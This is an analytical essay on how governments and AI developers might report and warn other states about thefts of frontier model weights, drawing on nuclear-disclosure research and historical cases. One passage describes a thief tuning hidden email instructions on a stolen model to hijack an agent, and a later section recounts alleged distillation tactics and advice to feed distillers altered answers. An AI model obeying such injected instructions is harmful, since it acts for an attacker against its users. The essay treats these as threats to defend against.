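California's deadlines come from the text of the law that Counsel Stack reproduces. New York may have an exception because its new office can approve federal rules as an alternative standard for incident reports, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. If the federal government adopted a reporting rule that allowed delays for national security, New York could accept a developer's compliance with that rule.

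Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An auditor who examined security records might find a theft that the company had kept quiet, though perhaps a year after it happened.

Staff and outsiders may also reveal a theft. New York's new office must accept reports from any member of the public, according to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk. SB 53 forbids developers to lie about catastrophic risks or how they manage them, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. A developer may be free to say nothing about stolen weights, but it could break the law by telling the public that it had kept a dangerous model secure.

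Congress may have provided another route in 2022, when it passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours. The duty does not begin until CISA issues a final rule. The agency expected to do so in September, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026), but Poireault (2026), in *US*, found key details still uncertain on 28 September. It is also unclear which AI developers the rule would cover. Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, describes an August report urging the government to give AI that status and put CISA in charge of protecting models and data centres. If the rule covered AI developers, the federal government could learn of a weight theft in confidence within three days, whether or not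 anyone had been injured.

### Confidential reports and the risk of leaks

A thief can read an SEC filing because it is public, but would learn of a confidential report to California's Office of Emergency Services or the EU's AI Office only through a leak or a spy. Legislators can therefore set short deadlines for confidential reports without allowing delays. An intelligence service that wants to keep watching a thief may still object, because with each report more people know that the theft was detected.

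In *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, Healey (2026) cites a US government finding that 22 federal agencies require cyber incident reports and only three accept another agency's form. He argues that governments should first decide what they need each report for, then set its contents and deadline accordingly. An office that can help catch a thief may need the details within hours, but one that compiles annual statistics could wait until a counterintelligence operation is over.

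In the earlier example, 200 people knew about the theft. If reports to several offices add another 50, the chance of a leak on any day rises from about 2 per cent to 2.5 per cent. That increase is small enough to accept if one of the offices can do something useful with the news. But officials may worry more about a few of the new readers than about the average one, especially if the thief already has a source in one of the offices.

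The EU code could conflict with a US request for secrecy. Suppose the FBI tells an American developer that a foreign state has stolen its weights, and asks it to stay silent to protect a spy. The Attorney General can delay the developer's SEC filing, but the Justice Department's guidelines note that the company may have other reporting duties. If the developer has signed the code, it has promised to tell European officials within five days. It would have to either break that promise or tell a foreign authority about a theft that its own government wanted to keep secret.

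### OpenAI's silence in 2023

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details from a forum where employees discussed the design of the company's technology. *The New York Times*, which revealed the break-in on 4 July 2024, reported that the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff and the board.

They chose not to tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also did not tell the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government and so saw no threat to national security.

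OpenAI therefore had no counterintelligence reason for its silence, such as letting investigators watch the hacker or protecting a secret source. Leaving out the FBI also made OpenAI's judgement harder to check, since the bureau might have been able to connect the hacker to other cases. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who then worked at OpenAI, wrote to the board after the breach that the company was not doing enough to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets.

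The company probably broke no disclosure law. It had no publicly traded shares, so the SEC's rule would not have applied even if it had already been in force, and breach laws did not cover discussions of AI design. The newer AI laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, would change little because they mention stolen weights but not stolen know-how, and nobody was hurt. The EU code might have required a report if the break-in counted as serious, but that report would have been confidential, so the public could still have learned of the break-in only from a journalist.

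### No duty to tell other states

All of these duties fall on companies, which can report only what they know. If a government learns of a weight theft from a spy and does not tell the developer, none of the deadlines begins. The Justice Department's guidelines let agencies decide whether to inform the company. The laws are therefore weakest when the developer has noticed nothing and a spy is the government's only source, which is also when the state has the strongest reason for secrecy.

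Even if the developer reports the theft, its government can keep the report secret. The Attorney General decides whether an announcement would endanger national security or public safety, and the guidelines do not require the Attorney General to consider how silence might affect people in other countries. California can pass incident reports to the federal government, but SB 53 does not require anyone to send them abroad. The EU's AI Office may share what it learns with member states, but the code does not require it to warn governments outside the EU, even if the stolen model might help someone attack their hospitals or power stations. Many states have agreed by treaty to inform one another about stolen nuclear material, but no treaty requires this for stolen model weights.

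## What silence costs other states, and how to warn them without exposing a source

When a government hides a weight theft, people abroad may face attacks by the stolen model without knowing it was stolen. Unless someone warns them, they can't strengthen their defences in time, protect services that rely on the same model, or help look for further copies. How much this harms them depends on what the model can do and how soon they would have faced a similar one anyway.

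### What a third state could do with a warning

Bengio and colleagues report that by February 2026 AI companies had found state-associated groups using AI tools in cyber operations. A developer can close the accounts of a group that uses its service, but it cannot cut off a thief who has the weights.

Newer models have also become much better at breaking into networks. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Both OpenAI models took over the institute's hardest simulated company network in every run they completed, without human help. The institute had switched off their safeguards, as a thief would. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168, so $1 million would pay for nearly 6,000 attempts.

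The simulated network had no defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Real networks often have defenders, and a warning would help them most. A hospital that expected such attacks could install overdue updates, move its backups out of an intruder's reach and have someone watch the network overnight. Without a warning, it would probably do these things later or not at all.

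A warning has limited benefit because other attackers may soon have similar tools. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that openly published models are about three months behind the frontier. If so, a prompt warning gives defenders roughly three extra months. Some countries also have too few specialists to use that time well, and would need help in addition to the warning.

Organisations that use a model whose weights were stolen face another danger. Suppose a ministry lets the model read incoming email and act on it. Any attacker can hide instructions in an email and hope the model follows them, but a thief with a private copy can first test thousands of wordings on it and send only one that works, so the developer never sees the failures. If the ministry knew about the theft, it could require a person to approve the model's actions, or switch to another model.

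Third states could also look for copies of the stolen model. A thief might rent computers abroad to run it, and the local police and cloud companies are best placed to notice. But they have no reason to look if nobody has told them about the theft.

### The disclosure dilemma

Governments faced a similar problem over war crimes in the 1990s. After Germany released drone photographs of mass graves in the former Yugoslavia, Serbian leaders had the graves dug up and the evidence scattered. The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson describe this in *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), their book on how states handle evidence that others have broken international rules.

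A state faces a "disclosure dilemma" only when revealing another state's violation would bring it both a gain, called the "incrimination benefit", and a loss, called the "adaptation cost". The loss occurs because others change their behaviour in ways that harm the state that spoke. For example, if a state announces a theft and the thief responds by arresting one of that state's spies, the loss of the spy is an adaptation cost.

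Even a successful disclosure can make it harder to collect intelligence afterwards. In 1962 the United States published photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba, which helped President Kennedy win support against the Soviet Union. A 2018 draft chapter of *Secrets in Global Governance*, by Carnegie and Carson, quotes an internal American assessment from 1963 that concluded the disclosures had damaged the country's ability to collect intelligence.

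Carnegie and Carson propose using an international organisation that can keep secrets. A state gives it the evidence in confidence, its experts check the evidence, and it publishes a conclusion without the sensitive details. The war crimes tribunal for Yugoslavia developed procedures of this kind, including closed hearings. American officials then gave it intelligence that helped prosecutors indict Slobodan Milošević, the Yugoslav president. Of the 106 international organisations in Carnegie and Carson's data, almost half have some process for handling confidential information.

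The best-developed test of the idea comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Until the early 1990s the agency mostly checked the nuclear activities that states declared to it. After learning that Iraq had hidden a large weapons programme, it began to accept intelligence from member states about one another, according to Ethics & International Affairs' *Briefly Noted* (2021), a review of the book.

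Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, found that after the IAEA became better at protecting intelligence, states shared more of it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. They collected new data on the intelligence that states gave the agency and analysed every case of nuclear proliferation they could identify. They drew on documents from the CIA, the IAEA and several archives (listed in their replication data).

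The increase in sharing fits the theory well. The drop in suspected facilities is harder to explain, because the Cold War ended and the IAEA gained wider inspection powers in the same period. Either change could have discouraged secret programmes even if the agency had been no better at keeping secrets.

The review also identifies two costs of using intelligence from states: a state that supplies it can influence what the IAEA investigates, and the secrecy conflicts with the aim of making international bodies more open. The United States shares the most intelligence with the IAEA, which has led the agency to examine Iran more closely than American allies such as Pakistan, according to the review. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) observed that many member states did not follow how the agency's methods were changing. A body that handled weight thefts could become similarly biased if governments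 reported thefts by their rivals but not by their friends.

The IAEA also has inspectors, an advantage that would be hard to copy. *International Verification and Intelligence* (Acton, 2014) explains that spies are good at finding the first signs of cheating, while international inspectors can visit a site and have more legitimacy. If a spy reports a hidden plant, inspectors can go there, collect their own evidence and publish that instead. No international agency has the power to search data centres for stolen models, and a body without that power could vouch for a secret report but would rarely find evidence to replace it.

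It would also have to keep the report away from the thief. An official at one international organisation told Carnegie and Carson that its members expected a few states known for cyber espionage to get into some of its systems. The members still found the arrangement useful because it kept out nearly everyone else. After a weight theft, those few states would be the most likely culprits, so a leak to them alone could expose the source.

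### When publicity weakens a rule

A state may also hide a violation it has detected because it fears that others will copy it. Carnegie and Carson, in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018), argue that news of a violation can weaken a rule in two ways. Other states may feel threatened and break the rule to defend themselves. Or they may conclude that the rule has less support than they thought, and that breaking it would do little harm to their reputation.

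Their game-theoretic model has a violator, another state that might follow it, and an enforcer who knows about the violation. In simplified form, suppose that the other state values keeping the rule at N, would gain b from nuclear weapons, and would gain a further d from them if the violator had them too. It keeps the rule if

N > b + rd

where r is its own estimate of the chance that the violator has secretly built a bomb.

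Suppose N is 5, b is 3 and d is 4. If the state puts r at 25 per cent, the right-hand side is 4, which is less than N, so the state keeps the rule. If the enforcer proves that the bomb exists, r becomes 1, the right-hand side rises to 7, and the state builds its own bomb. Unless the enforcer can make the violator back down, it therefore does best by hiding the violation. But if it becomes known for hiding violations, other states may put r above one half even when nobody has broken the rule, and start building bombs because they no longer take the enforcer's silence as evidence of compliance.

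Carnegie and Carson compared this prediction with 13 nuclear programmes, using declassified American documents to judge what officials expected at the time.

| | Officials expected the violator to give way | Officials did not expect it to give way |
|---|---|---|
| **Low risk that others would follow** | Algeria and Libya: disclosed | Argentina and Brazil: disclosed |
| **High risk that others would follow** | Iraq after 1990, North Korea, South Korea and Taiwan: disclosed | India, Iraq before 1990, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa: hidden |

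"Disclosed" here also includes telling other governments privately. In South Korea's case, American officials spoke privately to countries that might sell it nuclear technology, and leaked the story to newspapers. They also threatened to withhold loans and military aid. South Korea suspended its weapons programme in December 1976.

American officials did not think they could stop Israel from having nuclear weapons. In July 1969 Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". That September Nixon and Golda Meir, the Israeli prime minister, agreed to keep Israel's nuclear status secret. The story appeared in *The New York Times* within a year, but the officials had hoped only to prevent confirmation.

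All 13 cases fit the prediction, and the documents show that some officials reasoned this way. But Carnegie and Carson judged the risks themselves, and they accept that the United States had several other reasons to protect Pakistan. Hiding violations also had a drawback. Carnegie and Carson think the discovery of Iraq's programme, which American officials had helped to conceal in the 1980s, may have been one reason states later gave the IAEA more power.

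A thief of model weights resembles the states in the bottom right of the table, because nobody could check that it had deleted every copy. The argument favours silence if other governments would respond to news of the theft by stealing models themselves. This reason is diplomatic, though, so officials who rely on it should not present it as protection for a source.

The model also leaves out what matters most to a third state after a weight theft, which is that hearing about the theft lets it repair its own software. In the model, a state that hears of a violation can only break the rule or keep it. There is also less of a rule to protect, since many American officials regarded the OPM files as a fair target for spies, and governments have not agreed that model weights are different.

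### Stolen uranium and stolen weights

States have already agreed on a duty to warn each other of nuclear theft. *The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material*, which opened for signature in 1980, requires a state to take appropriate steps "as soon as possible" to inform other states that the theft seems to concern. The duty also covers credible threats of theft. If another state asks, states must also help recover the material as far as they can.

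The convention protects secrets as well. States must guard what others tell them in confidence and need not provide information that would jeopardise their own security. A government that learned of a theft from a spy could use this exception to withhold at least the details. The convention also excludes nuclear material kept for military purposes. If an AI treaty copied that exclusion, a government might argue that it did not have to report the theft of a model its armed forces used.

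Such a treaty is easier to write for nuclear material. A stolen kilogram of uranium leaves a gap in the inventory, so its owner can notice the loss and show it to others. Border guards can search for it with radiation detectors, and if the police recover it, the danger from that theft is over. After a weight theft, the developer still has its model, border guards have nothing to detect, and police who recover one copy can't tell whether others exist.

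Deciding which states to tell is also harder with a stolen model than with stolen uranium. Smugglers have to move uranium through particular countries, so a government can start by telling its neighbours. A thief can use a stolen model against a network anywhere, so nearly every state is "concerned", and a government that told them all would almost certainly be telling the thief too.

A treaty on model weights would therefore have to help states prepare for a stolen model instead of trying to recover it. It could require governments to warn others about what the model can do, while letting them keep secret who took it and how they know.

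### Warning others without showing the source

The safest warning depends on who needs it and what they have to do. A government can brief a few allies in confidence and show them evidence it would never publish, so the allies can search their own AI companies for the same intruder. The thief learns nothing unless somebody leaks, the thief is already spying on an ally, or the allies react too visibly. If developers in three countries close the same security hole in one week, the thief can infer that their governments have shared information and which part of the operation they know about.

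A government usually trusts too few allies to warn everyone who needs to know. In their draft chapter, Carnegie and Carson give the example of American officials who might trust Britain and Australia with raw intelligence about a nuclear programme but need votes from Ghana and Estonia. After a theft of model weights, the countries left out may include those with the weakest defences.

A sanitised warning can go to more states. It might say that attackers may soon be able to use an AI model of a certain ability without safeguards, and recommend precautions, but leave out the thief, the date and the developer. A thief who reads it will probably suspect that somebody has noticed the theft. But it helps the thief narrow down the possible sources only if it contains a fact that few people knew, or is sent when few people knew about the theft. The government may therefore have to wait until more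 people in the thief's organisation could have known.

Carnegie and Carson doubt that sanitised disclosures work, because without details other states cannot investigate for themselves and may suspect that the government is manipulating them. This objection is serious if the government wants them to impose sanctions, but less so if it only wants them to take precautions, which may be worthwhile even if the warning is probably false.

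Suppose installing updates early costs a hospital £10,000, and a successful attack would cost it £5 million. If the warning is true, the updates reduce the chance of such an attack by two percentage points, which is worth £100,000. The hospital should install them if it thinks the warning has more than a one-in-ten chance of being true. A government would want far better evidence before it accused another state of theft.

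### A second source and the Zimmermann telegram

If a warning needs proof, officials can look for another source that they are willing to reveal. Britain did this in 1917, when it wanted to show the United States a German telegram without admitting how it had read the message.

In January of that year Arthur Zimmermann, the German foreign secretary, proposed an alliance to Mexico in case the United States entered the First World War. Mexico was to recover Texas, New Mexico and Arizona. He sent the message to his embassy in Washington over an American diplomatic cable, which President Wilson had let Germany use for peace talks. British codebreakers were reading the traffic on that cable. If Britain had simply handed over the telegram, Germany would have learned that its codes were insecure, and the Americans that Britain was spying on them.

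The codebreakers realised that the embassy in Washington must have forwarded the message to Mexico City by commercial telegraph. A British agent obtained the forwarded copy in Mexico. It differed slightly from the original, so anyone who compared the published text with both versions would look for a leak in the Americas. American officials then found the embassy's message in the telegraph company's files, which let Wilson's government say that it had obtained the telegram on its own.

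Newspapers published the Zimmermann telegram on 1 March 1917. German officials questioned their staff in Mexico about who had handled the message, and Zimmermann soon admitted it was genuine. The United States entered the war in April, partly because of the telegram.

The cover story worked because the second copy was real and the Germans could believe that somebody had stolen it. It also took time, and Britain did not give the Americans the telegram until about five weeks after its codebreakers had first partly read it. Officials who spent five weeks looking for a second source after a weight theft would leave other states unprepared when a warning was most useful. They might do better to send a sanitised warning first and add the proof later.

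They would also need a second trace that somebody could plausibly have found without a tip, such as an old server log or a copy on a rented computer abroad. The thief might then conclude that the victim was lucky or had better security than expected. The victim is also unlikely to get a confession like Zimmermann's, because a government accused of stealing weights can say that it trained a similar model itself.

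### Sharing defences without the reason

The victim of a weight theft has one advantage that Britain lacked: its developer still has the model. The developer can use it to search widely used software for flaws the thief is likely to find, then report them to the companies that can fix them. Hospitals and power stations in other countries would receive the updates without learning what prompted the search.

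The thief could infer little from this, because developers and security firms already use AI to find flaws. A sudden burst of repairs might look suspicious, especially if it covered exactly the software the thief had been studying. The developer could avoid suspicion by searching more broadly than it needed to.

With this approach, people who don't know about the theft may not hurry to install the updates. A factory that would have stopped work for a day if it had known might instead wait six months for its next planned shutdown. Updates also don't protect against dangers outside software, such as the stolen model helping someone make a biological weapon. To keep the theft secret, a government would have to find other reasons to ask laboratories and companies that sell DNA to check their customers more carefully.

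Cloud companies could help look for copies in the same way. The developer could give them a test that identifies its model from the model's answers, and describe it as a defence against distillation. A thief who heard about the test would have no particular reason to think anyone had noticed a weight theft. But cloud companies usually cannot read their customers' private traffic, so the test would mainly find copies the thief offered to others.

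### What American agencies published about distillation

In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI showed how much a government is willing to say about the taking of AI capabilities. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They marked it for unrestricted sharing, so any government could use it.

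According to the agencies, Moonshot AI used a large amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model, and MiniMax tried to get Anthropic's coding tool to treat itself as a MiniMax product. The companies hid behind resellers known as "transfer stations" and switched to another route when a developer blocked them. The agencies advised American companies to look for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and to compare findings with one another.

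The agencies wrote that the Chinese government "likely" knew about the campaigns, but did not say that it ordered them. They did not explain how they knew any of this. Much of it could have come from the developers' records of accounts and questions, which the Chinese companies knew existed. Those records would not easily show which model a company had trained on the answers, so the companies might wonder whether the agencies also had a source inside. They could equally conclude that investigators had compared the finished models.

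The accusation also repeated earlier ones. A White House official had accused Moonshot AI in July, and Anthropic had made similar claims in February, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*. The companies therefore already knew they were under suspicion, so the agencies revealed less by accusing them again.

The advisory also shows why readers may distrust a warning without evidence. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied from between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until September 2025. This may be only a careless date, but readers cannot tell because the agencies published none of the underlying records.

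The agencies even advised developers to deceive suspected distillers by subtly changing the answers they give them. Because this advice was public, the Chinese companies have a reason to distrust every answer they collect, including the accurate ones. The tactic works against distillers because they have to keep asking the model questions, but not against a weight thief, who already has the whole model.

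If a developer had found a weight theft in its own logs and evicted the intruder, a government could publish a similar document that named the model, described the method and listed the signs other developers should look for. If the only evidence came from a spy, the government could safely publish little beyond the advice on how to prepare.

### International proposals in 2026

Neither of the main proposals of late 2026 yet contains a clear duty to warn other states about stolen weights. On 29 September six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reports that the companies have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. An auditor might discover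 a theft, but these steps do not commit anyone to tell a foreign government. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027 and could include a rule on reporting thefts to the US government.

Britain's proposal is closer to what third states need. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, announced on 30 November that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) lists the disclosure of risks and incidents among the compact's subjects. That could cover weight theft if the negotiators define an incident to include it. If they copy California's definition, a theft would count only once it had caused death or injury.

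They would also have to decide who receives the reports. The G20 includes the United States, China and other countries with capable intelligence services, so a report to every member could reach the thief. Most states are not members and would get no warning. A compact could instead require each government to send a sanitised warning to all states within a fixed time, and let it choose which states receive the evidence.
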